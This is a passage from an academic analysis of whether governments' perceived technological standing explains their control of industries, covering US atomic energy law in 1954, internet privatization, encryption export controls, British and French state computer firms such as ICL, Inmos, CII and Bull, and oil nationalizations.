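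After the Soviet test, Washington wanted to speed up weapons production, which the state already ran. Private power stations would have competed with weapons production for uranium. This is consistent with the earlier model, in which a more intense race makes leaders less willing to let companies in if doing so slows the work they value most.

### Why Congress opened the industry in 1954

By 1953 several obstacles had weakened. The Commission had shown that reactors could generate electricity, uranium was less scarce, and companies were asking to take part. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Commission for both houses of Congress, heard more than 50 witnesses during a month of hearings that summer.

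In public, officials stressed the race with other countries. Gordon Dean, the Commission's retiring chairman, told the hearings that losing America's "present leadership in nuclear power development" would be a major setback. Chet Holifield, a Democratic member of the committee, said the United States would not take second place to the Soviet Union. In October 1953 Thomas Murray, one of the commissioners, described a "nuclear power race" and warned that if the Soviet Union won, countries short of energy would be drawn to it. British progress worried people too, though less. Mazuzan and Walker conclude that these fears gave the programme much of its urgency, because the United States would not need nuclear electricity for at least a generation.

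In private, officials discussed cost more than foreign competition. The minutes of the National Security Council (1953) for May 6 concern a reactor that the government had been developing for an aircraft carrier but no longer wanted for that purpose. The Commission asked to turn it into a civilian power reactor, at a total cost of about $100 million unless private investors took over. George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, asked whether this meant abandoning the policy of not competing with private industry. President Dwight Eisenhower replied that the administration would try to change the Atomic Energy Act "to open the field to private industry", and that meanwhile it should not waste what it had already spent. Murray argued that without the project the government would have fooled the public about the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The published extract of the discussion does not mention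 Soviet or British civil reactors, but five months later Murray based his public argument on the race with other countries.

The National Security Council (1953) returned to the subject on December 15 and discussed whether companies should be able to buy fissionable material or only lease it. Lewis Strauss, Dean's successor, wanted to allow both and hoped the proceeds would eventually repay the government's whole investment in atomic energy. He added that the question was somewhat academic until the armed forces had all the material they needed. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Eisenhower (1954) likewise presented private participation as a way to relieve taxpayers of an enormous cost.

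Officials did express fear of losing the lead in secret, but this was after the new law had passed, and they were discussing help for reactors abroad, not who should own reactors at home. The minutes of the National Security Council (1955) from February 1955, six months after the law, show John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, dreading what would happen "if the Soviets should get ahead of us". Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, thought it would be a terrible mistake even to let them draw level, and Eisenhower urged the meeting not to give up "our great lead". Those at the meeting disagreed about how well the country was doing. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, believed that people overestimated American progress in nuclear power, while Strauss believed that they underestimated it.

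The dates also limit how much rivals' achievements can explain. The Eisenhower administration had settled on greater private involvement by the spring of 1953. The Soviet Union connected its first small nuclear power station to the grid at Obninsk in late June 1954, after the Joint Committee had finished its hearings on the bill. Britain began building Calder Hall in 1953 and opened it in 1956. Still, Dean's testimony shows that some American officials feared such projects before they succeeded.

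Fear of foreign progress did not clearly favour private ownership, since both rivals were building their reactors through the state. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) describes how Democrats in Congress argued that only a strong government programme could keep the country ahead, and objected to giving private companies a technology that the public had paid for. Republicans favoured private ownership, and won after more than six months of debate and one of the longest filibusters in the Senate's history. Two years later, Holifield and Senator Albert Gore Sr. backed a bill that would have had the Commission build large power reactors itself. It passed the Senate but failed in the House. Worry about falling behind could therefore support either policy, and the choice depended largely on party and budget.

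Leaders' statements suggest that the United States felt ahead when it loosened control in 1954, which counts against the simple form of the standing hypothesis. A defender could reply that a threatened lead affects a government much as being behind does, but that is closer to Taylor's theory of creative insecurity, in which outside threats matter more than rank. The 1954 Act fits Taylor's theory better, but the five-year delay after the Soviet test doesn't fit either theory very well.

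### Private reactors with government fuel

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and operate reactors under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. Companies with cleared staff gained access to more technical information, and inventors could again patent civilian uses of atomic energy. The government kept control of weapons and still owned all the fuel.

A utility could own a power station but had to lease its uranium from the Commission. It paid one charge for using the uranium and another for the amount the reactor consumed. Any plutonium that formed in the fuel immediately belonged to the government. The Commission paid the utility a "fair price" for producing it and could guarantee that price for up to seven years. The licence gave the utility no right to sell the nuclear material, and the government could take it back in a war or national emergency.

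The Commission itself had argued that it was impractical to allow private ownership of reactors but not of their fuel, and most of the industry agreed. The president of Babcock and Wilcox, a manufacturer of boilers and other heavy equipment, warned that the ban on private fuel would put off investors. The Joint Committee kept the ban because its members believed, probably correctly, that Congress would never let companies own material that could go into a bomb. Under the resulting law, a company could own a reactor, but the government owned the fuel because of its military value.

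Opening the industry also required a new rule on how firms used their patents. Companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse had learned the technology at public expense, as contractors. The Department of Justice (1957) later recalled the fear that these companies would quickly dominate the new industry and deter newcomers. Eisenhower and the Commission therefore wanted to require inventors to share important patents during a transition period, which Congress set at five years.

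The Act removed a legal barrier to private reactors but did little to speed up a technology that could not yet pay for itself. Soon after it passed, the Commission invited companies to build demonstration reactors, offering free research in its laboratories and loans of fuel. It received only four proposals. Holl and colleagues report that none strictly followed the selection criteria, and that two of the applicants wanted the government to run the project with industry's help. The more assistance the Commission gave, the more a private reactor resembled Shippingport, the government-owned reactor in Pennsylvania that grew out of the abandoned carrier project.

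The government owned the fuel for another decade. Congress ended that monopoly in 1964, as *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*, an encyclopedia entry on the law, also records. Companies could then own fuel, and operators of power reactors had to own theirs by mid-1973. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson had announced that the country would cut its production of enriched uranium by a quarter and close four plutonium reactors, because the armed forces no longer needed as much. This fits Strauss's 1953 remark that private purchases would have to wait until military needs were met. The end of the monopoly is hard to connect with any drop in American confidence.

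### The internet's transfer to private companies

The internet also began as a military project. The Defense Department paid for its forerunner, the ARPANET, from 1969. In 1983 the department moved its operational traffic to a separate network, so the part that universities used had lost most of its direct military importance long before businesses began using it.

From the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds research, paid for a national network called NSFNET. From 1988 Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, ran the network's backbone (the fast lines that joined regional networks) under a contract with the foundation, working with IBM and the telephone company MCI. The foundation allowed research and education traffic but barred ordinary business traffic. Companies that wanted to carry business traffic built their own backbones, and in 1991 three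 of them agreed to exchange it directly.

In 1992 Congress let the National Science Foundation support networks that also carried traffic unrelated to research and education, as long as the added uses made the networks better for researchers too. To prepare for its withdrawal, the foundation sponsored four exchange points where private networks could connect. It also gave regional networks temporary grants, which shrank each year, to buy service from commercial carriers. On April 30, 1995, it shut down the NSFNET backbone and kept only a smaller high-speed research network, which MCI ran. The government had mostly been paying for a service, so it had no major public asset to sell. Its rule against business traffic ended when the backbone shut down.

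How the US government saw its technological standing in these years is less clear than it seems in hindsight. In the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991, Congress found that the United States led the world in advanced computing but that "that lead is being challenged by foreign competitors", by which many members meant Japan. Congress responded by authorising more federal money for research and networks. It did not remove rules on companies, because there were few to remove. The foundation's withdrawal also had a practical explanation, since a research agency had no reason to keep paying for something companies were willing to sell.

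The better test came two years after the handover, when the internet had become a business and American companies led it. On July 1, 1997, President Bill Clinton published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which Ira Magaziner, a White House adviser, had drafted with officials from many agencies. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. The *Framework* said governments should avoid undue restrictions and, where they had to act, keep the law simple, predictable and minimal. It called for a world without tariffs on goods and services delivered online, and favored industry's own codes over a general privacy law. It also noted that American exports of software, entertainment and various information and professional services already exceeded $40 billion a year.

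That figure suggests why a leading country might want light rules. If it expects its companies to win in an open market, it benefits from persuading other governments not to tax or regulate them, which is hard to do while taxing and regulating them at home. Confidence would then lead to less control over conduct, contrary to the standing hypothesis. The Framework is a public document meant to promote a policy, so it isn't the best evidence of what officials privately believed, but nothing in it suggests that the government thought it was losing.

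Congress was less consistent. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to transmit indecent material to children online, yet the same law declared that the internet's free market should remain "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The Supreme Court struck down the main indecency provisions on June 26, 1997, five days before Clinton published the Framework. The hypothesis predicts that a confident country will try to tighten conduct rules, as Congress did here, but parents' alarm about pornography explains the attempt without any reference to foreign rivals.

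### Export controls on encryption

Encryption software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. American law never limited its use at home, but until late 1996 the government classified most strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to keep reading them.

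The export rules depended on the length of the encryption key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. From 1992 companies could export some products with 40-bit keys fairly easily, so Netscape, which made the leading web browser at the time, produced a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everybody else. The weak keys soon became almost useless. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, so an equivalent search for a 40-bit key at the same speed would take about three seconds.

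Software companies argued that the controls no longer kept strong encryption from foreigners, who simply bought it from foreign suppliers. Clinton rejected this argument in an executive order of November 1996. He moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules, but stated that exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad. For the next two years, the government offered to let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a system that would let officials with legal authority obtain the key. The Framework of 1997 praised private leadership but also supported key recovery.

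Evidence of foreign supply kept growing. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Lance Hoffman of George Washington University and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. One of Hoffman's co-authors worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software and stood to gain from looser export rules. The count also doesn't show how many people bought the products. Still, so many products make it hard to believe that a determined foreign buyer had to depend on an American company.

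In September 1999 the administration announced that it would give up most of its controls on encryption exports. New rules in January 2000 let companies export products with keys of any length to private customers after a single technical review, except to seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism. Later that year the government dropped the licence requirement for sales to the European Union and several other allies. The reviews still gave officials some knowledge of new products whose export they could no longer block.

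This sequence comes closer to the standing hypothesis than anything else in either American case. The government kept an exit control while its companies led, and relaxed it when foreign competitors threatened that lead. But American software still dominated the world market in 2000, and there is little sign that officials thought otherwise. The control had become less useful, because a ban on exports achieves little if customers can buy the same thing in another country, even when the country imposing it is far ahead in everything else. The government also faced other pressure to relax the control. A federal appeals court ruled in May 1999 that the controls on encryption source code violated freedom of speech, though it later withdrew the ruling so that the case could be reheard. More than half the members of the House had signed a bill to loosen the rules, and online shops and banks needed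 secure connections with foreign customers.

### Military value within each technology

Comparing atomic energy with the internet leaves many other factors uncontrolled, because very different administrations made the two decisions half a century apart. Comparing decisions within each field is more useful. In 1997 President Clinton told governments to leave online commerce alone but still required licences to export strong encryption. Beliefs about the country's technological standing can't explain that difference, since they were the same in both cases.

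| Item | Military value | Federal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Material for bombs | Government title until 1964 |
| Power reactors | Can produce plutonium | Government monopoly until 1954, then private ownership under licence |
| Radioactive by-products for medicine and research | Little | Distribution to outside users from 1946 |
| Strong encryption | Hides messages from American intelligence | Export controls, mostly relaxed by 2000 |
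| Internet backbone and online trade | Little by the 1990s | Private operation, few new rules |

The pattern of control closely follows military value but, at least in 1954, had little to do with the danger of accidents. Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of health and safety in the history of the 1954 Act, which left safety standards to the Commission. House and Senate reports on the bill asserted that more private participation need not bring more hazards to the public. Reactors held dangerous radioactive waste, but legislators saw little risk in them and a great deal in private stocks of bomb material. Danger, like technological standing, should therefore be assessed as leaders perceived it when they wrote the rule.

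A technology's military value explains whether the government controlled it better than it explains when the government gave up control. The government gave up each control once that control no longer served its military purpose well. Plutonium was as deadly in 1964 as in 1954, but by 1964 the arsenal had enough of it. By 2000, foreigners could get encryption elsewhere, although it was still as useful to spies and criminals as it had been in 1996.

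A rival's progress can give a government reason to loosen some controls and tighten others. Once another country knows how to do something, secrecy and export bans protect less, so a government may relax them just as its lead shrinks. Custody of a scarce material doesn't lose its value this way. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the United States had less reason to guard its nuclear secrets but more reason to stockpile uranium, and for the next few years the need for uranium mattered more.

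## State-backed computer makers in Britain and France, 1964 to 1986

In the 1960s the British and French governments knew that the United States was far ahead of them in computers. At the end of 1967 the United States had 35,000 of the Western world's 50,000 computers, while Britain had about 1,400. Both governments arranged mergers of their computer companies, paid for research and bought shares, and in 1982 France nationalized much of its electronics industry. This contradicts the broad form of the standing hypothesis, which predicts that both governments would have left their computer companies alone.

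### General Electric's purchase of Bull and the nuclear embargo

The Compagnie des Machines Bull, in Paris, was one of Europe's leading makers of data-processing machines, but by 1964 it was short of money. General Electric, the American conglomerate, offered to buy about a fifth of the company. The French government refused and tried to organise a rescue by French companies and banks. When that fell short, it let General Electric take control later that year. French officials wanted to keep foreign investors out because they felt France was behind in technology, but they didn't have the money to do so.

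In April 1964 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* told American agencies not to help France build its own strategic nuclear force. Two computer sales to France came under review that autumn. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Rusk was still unsure whether blocking them would hold back the French weapons programme enough to justify interfering with trade. *Séminaire supercalculateurs* (2013), a set of slides from the French computing research institute Inria, dates the refusal of an export licence to May 1965, though other accounts put it in 1966.

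The embargo, often cited as the reason France started its own computer programme, applied only to nuclear weapons work. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other European country, according to Inria. Seven came from the same Control Data series that had interested the French atomic energy agency. Still, the embargo hurt French pride. Ten years after the embargo, Kissinger told President Gerald Ford in *Control Data Corporation Request for Export License* that France attached "very great practical and symbolic significance" to buying one large American computer for weapons research.

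French worries about American companies also went beyond the embargo. *Plan Calcul* (2022), an article based on French archives, lists among its sources a July 1965 note in de Gaulle's presidential papers on the problems caused by a "massive" increase in foreign investment in electronics. The note is dated a year before the government acted, so it is evidence of beliefs held before the policy, which is missing for China's crackdown.

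### The Plan Calcul and CII

De Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a national computing programme, in 1966. It merged two small French manufacturers, CAE and SEA, into the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII) to make medium-sized business computers. The programme also included a large scientific computer, but Inria describes the plans for it as very vague. The nuclear embargo was therefore probably not the main motive, since a response to it should have put the large computer first.

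Private electrical companies owned CII, and the state was supposed to help it get started and then step back. Officials wanted to avoid what the French call an arsenal system, in which the state commissions a product, pays for its development and then buys it, as it does with weapons. *Plan Calcul* finds that the government still became CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer. CII also relied partly on American technology. Its 10070 computer was of American origin, according to Patstec, a French programme that preserves scientific heritage.

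In 1975 the government gave up on an independent, purely French company and approved CII's merger with Honeywell Bull. (Honeywell, also an American manufacturer, had bought General Electric's computer business in 1970.) TIME called the policy a "chimera" and reported that the state controlled 24 percent of CII by then. French shareholders got 53 percent of the merged company and Honeywell 47 percent. The state still promised it about 1.2 billion francs in subsidies over four years and about 4 billion francs in public orders.

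### The merger that formed ICL

In Britain, Harold Wilson's Labour government set up a Ministry of Technology in October 1964 and gave it responsibility for computers. In 1965 the ministry offered International Computers and Tabulators (ICT) up to £5 million to launch a new range. In 1968 the minister, Tony Benn, asked Parliament to approve ICT's merger with English Electric's computer business to form International Computers Limited (ICL).

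Benn's speech to Parliament (Hansard, 1968) leaves little doubt that the government thought British companies were too small to compete with American manufacturers, which could spread their research costs over a huge home market supported by defence and space spending. Benn said Britain could not "afford to depend wholly on foreign or foreign-controlled manufacturers."

The state bought 10.5 percent of ICL's parent company for £3.5 million, paying a tenth at once and the rest in 1972. It also promised up to £13.5 million in research grants. Former ICT shareholders held 53.5 percent, and English Electric and the telecommunications manufacturer Plessey had 18 percent each, according to the Science Museum Group's *International Computers Limited*. The state paid £1 a share and Plessey paid £3. At Plessey's price the government's holding would have cost £10.5 million, £7 million more than it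 paid, so the company in effect gave back about half of the grants by selling the state shares cheaply.

Benn insisted that this was "not a nationalisation" and that the government did not intend to take control. The government could nominate a director and would receive regular reports on research. It would pay the grants in full only if ICL increased its own research spending by at least a set amount. This last condition was a form of control, but it pushed the company to develop new products faster. In the earlier illustrative model, s was positive, and a government that feels behind should want more control of this kind. Gerschenkron's theory of backward economies predicts the same.

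ICL's treatment under competition law fits the narrower claim that governments that feel behind relax their conduct rules. The company had about half of British computer orders at the time, yet the Board of Trade chose not to refer the merger that formed it to the Monopolies Commission. The government thus avoided a review that might have delayed its national champion, while also buying shares in it.

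The government was worried about trade as well as about falling behind. It had devalued the pound in November 1967, and Benn told the House of Commons that the ministry "really exists to help to make money for Britain". Importing computers would worsen the trade deficit, while ICL expected to export £26 million worth that year. The government might therefore have backed ICL even if British technology had been as good as IBM's. But Benn also described dependence on foreign manufacturers as a danger in its own right.

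The Conservatives kept the shares when they returned to power in 1970. They told Parliament that they did not intervene in ICL's daily management and that they left product decisions to the company (Hansard (1970)). But they continued to give it grants, which mattered far more to ICL than the state's vote as a shareholder. Hansard's *International Computers Limited* puts public investment in the group at about £30 million between January 1969 and the early 1970s, several times the cost of the shares.

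### The National Enterprise Board and Inmos

Labour returned to power in 1974 and the next year created the National Enterprise Board to buy and hold company shares for the state. The board took over the ICL shares and raised the holding to about a quarter of the company. It also held companies the state had rescued, such as the car maker British Leyland, so only part of its work concerned new technology.

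In 1978 the government decided that Britain needed its own source of mass-market microchips. Through the board, it promised £25 million to a new company, Inmos, with another £25 million to follow. Two of the three founders were American, and Inmos began work in Colorado before it opened a design centre in Bristol and a factory in Newport. Peter Shore, who had been in the Labour cabinet at the time, recalled in a 1984 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard that the private sector was not making such chips while "America and Japan were roaring ahead".

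Ministers in Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government, elected in 1979, disliked state ownership and wanted to sell the board's companies, but they were unwilling to let them fail. The government sold the ICL shares in December 1979 for about £37 million. When ICL nearly collapsed in 1981, the government guaranteed £200 million of its loans. It also paid Inmos the second £25 million, after long hesitation.

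By 1984 Inmos had about 70 percent of the world market for one specialised kind of memory chip, according to Shore. The American telephone company AT&T wanted to buy Inmos's factories, while ICL would take the Bristol design centre. Shore called the idea "little short of technological treason". Three weeks later Norman Tebbit, the trade and industry secretary, announced the sale of the board's 76 percent holding to a British company, Thorn EMI, for £95 million. Shore asked why the government had not kept a golden share to stop a later sale to a foreign buyer. Tebbit replied that the government did not want such a share in Thorn EMI and could not keep controlling a company it had sold (Hansard, 1984).

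The two men agreed that Inmos mattered and that foreign competition was severe. A Conservative member said Britain was so low in the world league of chip producers "as to be almost invisible", and another said that its largest company ranked thirtieth. Labour had founded Inmos as a state company because it thought Britain was behind, and the Conservatives sold it for the same reason.

The Thatcher government increased its spending on technology while it was selling companies. Tebbit said that his department's support for research and product development had risen from about £50 million in 1978–79 to more than £200 million in 1983–84. Prices rose by roughly 70 percent in those years, so support grew to about two and a half times its earlier level in real terms. A belief that Britain was behind may explain the funding, but it can't explain the government's choice between owning a company and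 giving it a grant.

### Why France nationalized in 1982

François Mitterrand became president in May 1981, and the Socialists won a large majority in parliament the following month. A law of February 1982 nationalized five industrial groups, including the electronics company Thomson-Brandt. The bill did not name Bull, according to an index from the Sénat, the upper house. The state gained control of Bull through Saint-Gobain, a nationalized glass maker that had bought a stake in it, and through an agreement in which Honeywell reduced its holding in Bull from 47 percent to just under 20 percent.

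Mitterrand gave a technological reason for nationalization in September 1981, saying it would provide France with the tools of the next century. But the Socialists and Communists had already listed companies to nationalize in their common programme of June 1972, including Thomson-Brandt and Honeywell-Bull. According to Tendance Claire (2017), a far-left group, the alliance broke up in 1977 over how much further nationalization should go. When the finance minister, Jacques Delors, suggested a pause in the reforms, Mitterrand refused one until the government had carried out the programme, as Papers Past's *Mitterrand’s dream, bosses’ nightmare* reported in January 1982.

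The other companies on the list also suggest that technology was a secondary motive. They made glass, aluminium and chemicals. TIME's *France's Private Banks Go Public* reported plans to take over the 36 largest private banks and investment houses too, which fear of American computers does not explain.

In parliament the Socialists defended the nationalization law mainly as the will of the voters. The constitution allows the state to take property only when public necessity requires it. André Laignel, a Socialist deputy, argued that public necessity is whatever the people's representatives say it is (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu intégral*, 1981). He told an opponent that being in the political minority made him legally wrong. Another opposition deputy asked why the state should not also take over the makers of pressure cookers. Laignel's argument would have justified nationalizing them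 or anything else.

The government also presented the takeovers as a rescue. A Socialist prime minister later told the Assemblée nationale that foreign banks were now offering such companies good terms, and asked who would have lent to them in 1981. An opposition deputy called out that the state was guaranteeing them. Both arguments have some merit. Several of the groups had been losing money, and private owners might not have put in more. But a bank's willingness to lend to a company with a state guarantee is weak evidence that the company has improved.

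Worry about falling behind in technology probably affected what the French government did with Thomson and Bull after nationalizing them. The plan it adopted in 1982 for the whole electronics industry is better evidence of that worry than the nationalization law is.

### The same worry under different governments

| Date | Government | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Gaullist, France | Refusal, then acceptance, of General Electric's offer for Bull |
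| 1966 | Gaullist, France | Plan Calcul and the creation of CII |
| 1968 | Labour, Britain | ICL merger, with a 10.5 percent state holding |
| 1975 | Centre-right, France | CII's merger with Honeywell Bull |
| 1978 | Labour, Britain | State funding for Inmos |
| 1979 | Conservative, Britain | Sale of the ICL shares |
| 1982 | Socialist, France | Nationalization of Thomson and Bull |
| 1984 | Conservative, Britain | Sale of Inmos |
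| 1986 | Gaullist-led, France | Start of privatization |

Neither Britain nor France caught up with the United States in computers between 1964 and 1986, and I know of no sign that the leaders of either country thought theirs had.

 

Their policies nevertheless changed direction several times. A constant belief can't explain those reversals, which mostly followed elections.

Party labels only partly explain these policies, because the parties changed too. Gaullists created the Plan Calcul, and twenty years later a Gaullist prime minister, Jacques Chirac, began selling state companies, starting with Saint-Gobain. By then confidence in markets had grown on the French right, as it had among British Conservatives. Chirac's government did not get as far as selling Thomson or Bull. In May 1993 the next conservative government announced the sale of 21 companies, and Mitterrand objected that some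 should stay in state hands "in the nation's interests", according to *Air France and Renault on new privatisation list* (Nundy, 1993).

These cases count against the broad form of the hypothesis. The British and French governments bought into computer companies because they felt they were behind, at least in 1966, 1968 and 1978. Fear of the technology is not a plausible alternative explanation, since few people in the 1960s thought business computers were dangerous. The French nationalizations of 1982 are much weaker evidence, because the Socialists would probably have carried them out whatever they believed about American technology.

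The narrower claim about conduct rules is mostly untested here. Britain waived a merger inquiry for ICL, but computer makers faced few other rules that a government could have relaxed.

### Whether the companies were worth saving

*Plan Calcul* concludes that the French programme shrank from a plan for a normal industry into a state arsenal programme. French writers have long disagreed about who was to blame. A 1976 book by Jean-Michel Quatrepoint and Jacques Jublin has "the assassination of the Plan Calcul" in its title, which implies that the government ended something worth keeping. Jean-Pierre Brulé, who had run CII-Honeywell Bull, titled his 1993 book *L'informatique, malade de l'État*, roughly "computing, made sick by the state".

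Results also differed within the programme. In *Les périphériques, un objet central*, the historian Pierre Mounier-Kuhn studied the makers of printers, disk drives and other equipment that connects to computers. SPERAC, the state's chosen champion in that field, soon failed, but public tenders open to several suppliers kept competition alive. State money seems to have done more good when it went to whoever made the best offer than when it went to one company picked in advance.

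Despite the support, Britain's share of the output of the five leading countries fell from 9 percent in 1970 to 5 percent, according to figures Shore quoted from the chairman of an official committee on information technology. Imports took 54 percent of the British market in 1983. These are poor results for a policy meant to reduce dependence on foreign manufacturers, although Japan's rapid growth would have reduced the other countries' shares of output anyway.

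Inmos did better financially than its reputation suggests. According to Hansard (1992), the state made a profit of £29.6 million on a holding it valued at £65.9 million, though inflation accounts for much of that. Critics said at the time that the sale price was too low. But Tech Monitor reported that Inmos then lost £17 million and £10 million in successive years under Thorn EMI, so the government may have sold at a good moment. The National Enterprise Board's other ventures were less successful. Tebbit listed losses of about £118 million on four of them, almost four times the profit on Inmos, but he had an obvious interest in choosing the worst.

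Defenders of state support reply that the companies would have vanished without it. Benn said the industry recognised that it might not have got started without the 1965 loan to ICT, and that no country had kept a computer industry without substantial government help. His claim about other countries is hard to dispute, because the American industry had grown through defence contracts. ICL survived as a British company for two decades, until Japan's Fujitsu bought 80 percent of it in 1990 (Archives of IT).

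Bull's history weakens this defence. It received American capital and management in 1964, survived without becoming the state's champion, and was strong enough in 1975 to absorb the company that the state had created to replace it. Without the Plan Calcul, France would therefore have lost French ownership of its computer industry more than the industry itself. Whether French ownership was worth the money depends on how much a government fears dependence on foreign owners and how long it can keep them out. In Britain, Inmos passed to a foreign owner in 1989, when Thorn EMI sold it to SGS-Thomson, a chipmaker partly owned by the French state-owned company Thomson.

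## Oil nationalizations and the bargaining power of governments

Britain and France mostly bought into computer companies that were struggling, whereas governments of oil-producing countries have tended to take over companies when business was good. They have done so often enough for economists to study the pattern statistically, and the usual explanation doesn't involve technological rivals.

### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

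Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, set out this explanation in *Sovereignty at Bay* in 1971. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how it works. At first the foreign company has more bargaining power, because it can choose between several countries and knows how to extract the oil. The host government attracts it with low taxes or other good terms. The company then spends heavily on wells and pipelines that it can't take away if the government changes its mind.

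If the project succeeds and the company sends home larger profits than anyone expected, officials start to feel they made a poor deal. Local firms have meanwhile learned some of the business, so the country needs the company less. The original bargain has gone out of date, or "obsolesced", and the government can now demand higher taxes or, in the extreme case, seize the whole project.

Companies have some bargaining power too. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation. Anaconda, also American, had no allies in Chile and got nothing. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy programme by moving their drilling rigs out of the country, cancelling investments and getting the US government to take their side.

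The theory works much less well outside mining and oil. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Governments could gain the upper hand where the technology was mature. Where it kept changing, the companies lost bargaining power very slowly and could even gain it. Vernon had allowed for this, and it also happened in oil, where deep offshore drilling was hard enough that the companies regained some of the power they had lost on land.

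### Oil prices and the timing of nationalizations

The best-known statistical study is *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011), which covers nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006. It extends Kobrin's list of government seizures of foreign-owned oil producers and records whether a seizure took place in each country and year. *High oil prices and return resource nationalism*, a VoxEU article by the same economists, summarises an earlier version of the study, with 73 nationalizations up to 2002. Most of the 73 took place in the 1970s, when oil was expensive. Nationalizations almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and resumed when prices recovered.

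Governments tend to seize oil companies when the companies are worth most. Yet private companies usually run oil fields more efficiently, so a government should do better by leaving them in charge and taxing the windfall. In Guriev and colleagues' model, this arrangement sometimes fails because no outside court can enforce it, so each side keeps its word only while it benefits from doing so. The company could keep a year's revenue without paying tax, and the government could respond by taking the field. The company will therefore never pay more tax than the field is worth to it in future years.

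As an example with invented numbers, suppose the company expects future profits of 30 from a field, so it will pay at most 30 in tax this year. In an ordinary year the field earns 40, so the government collects 30 and would gain only 10 more by seizing the field. In a boom the field earns 100, but the company still won't pay more than 30, so a seizure would bring in an extra 70. If losing the company's expertise would cost the government 40 over the following years, the government seizes the field in the boom but not in the ordinary year.

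The example assumes that the boom is temporary and leaves the field's future value unchanged. To measure such windfalls, Guriev and colleagues used the part of the oil price that the previous year's price and a long-run trend do not predict. In the equation

ln pₜ = α ln pₜ₋₁ + β₁ + β₂t + β₃t² + εₜ

pₜ is the price in year t, and the shock εₜ is what remains after the other terms have done their work. They found that nationalization was more likely when prices were high in this sense and when political institutions were weak, for example because no parliament or court could restrain the leader. Both results held when they compared each country only with itself in other years. The pattern therefore doesn't arise simply because some countries are always readier to nationalize than others.

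The clearest figures on the size of the effect come from *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi, 2014), which covers 62 oil-producing countries between 1945 and 2005. Mahdavi counted a different event, the creation of an oil company with majority state ownership. When the price shock rose from its average to three standard deviations above it, a country's estimated chance of nationalizing in a given year rose from about 1 percent to 4 percent. Among 60 countries, that would mean going from about one nationalization every 20 months to more than two a year. The estimated chance fell from 3 percent under full autocracy to less than 1 percent under full democracy.

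Even so, nationalization was rare, and these variables often fail to predict it. The United States had an estimated 10 percent chance of nationalizing its oil industry in 1974 and has never done so. Iran nationalized its industry in 1951, when prices were low and its leaders faced more constraints than most autocrats. Mahdavi attributes this to resentment that Britain had received more of the profit from Iranian oil than Iran had for two decades. Saudi Arabia, which split its oil profits almost equally with the United States, did not nationalize until 1974.

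Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, also found more seizures at high prices, but they took most of their list of seizures from Guriev and colleagues, so this is only partly independent confirmation. They disagree with Guriev and colleagues about the mechanism, because in practice oil companies don't usually refuse to pay their taxes. In their account, governments want steady income and companies provide it, paying relatively well when oil is cheap in return for keeping more when it is expensive. Governments are therefore most tempted to break the arrangement in a boom. Their data on 2,468 contracts in 38 countries show that tax payments rise roughly in a straight line with the oil price, and few contracts give the government a sharply larger share of a windfall. One possible reason is that asking for such a clause might make a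 government look as if it were already considering expropriation.

They also found that seizures were more likely in countries with more experience of producing oil, since these countries could better manage without the foreign company. Capability does seem to make governments bolder, but the relevant measure is the country's ability compared with the company's, so a government could be well behind its rivals technologically and still feel able to run an oil field.

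In all these estimates, it is hard to separate the effect of the oil price from that of other worldwide changes, because the price is the same for every country in a given year. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *I'll pay you later*, point to one such change. Until the late 1960s Western powers were willing to protect their oil companies by force, as when the CIA and British intelligence backed the coup against Iran's prime minister in 1953. Decolonization and the Vietnam War made this much harder, and by 1973 producing countries could see that nobody was likely to invade them. The threat of force did not return in the 1980s and 1990s, yet nationalizations nearly stopped when oil became cheap. This is evidence that the price had an effect of its own, although by then there were also fewer foreign-owned fields left to take.

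### Russia and the Sakhalin-2 project

In 1994 Russia signed the contract for Sakhalin-2, an oil and gas project off its Pacific coast. Russia was short of money, and oil sold for about $16 a barrel. The terms let the foreign investors recover their costs before the state received most of its share. Shell later held 55 percent of the project, and the Japanese companies Mitsui and Mitsubishi held the rest. In 2005 Shell doubled its estimate of the cost of the main phase to about $20 billion, so the Russian state would have to wait longer for most of its share.

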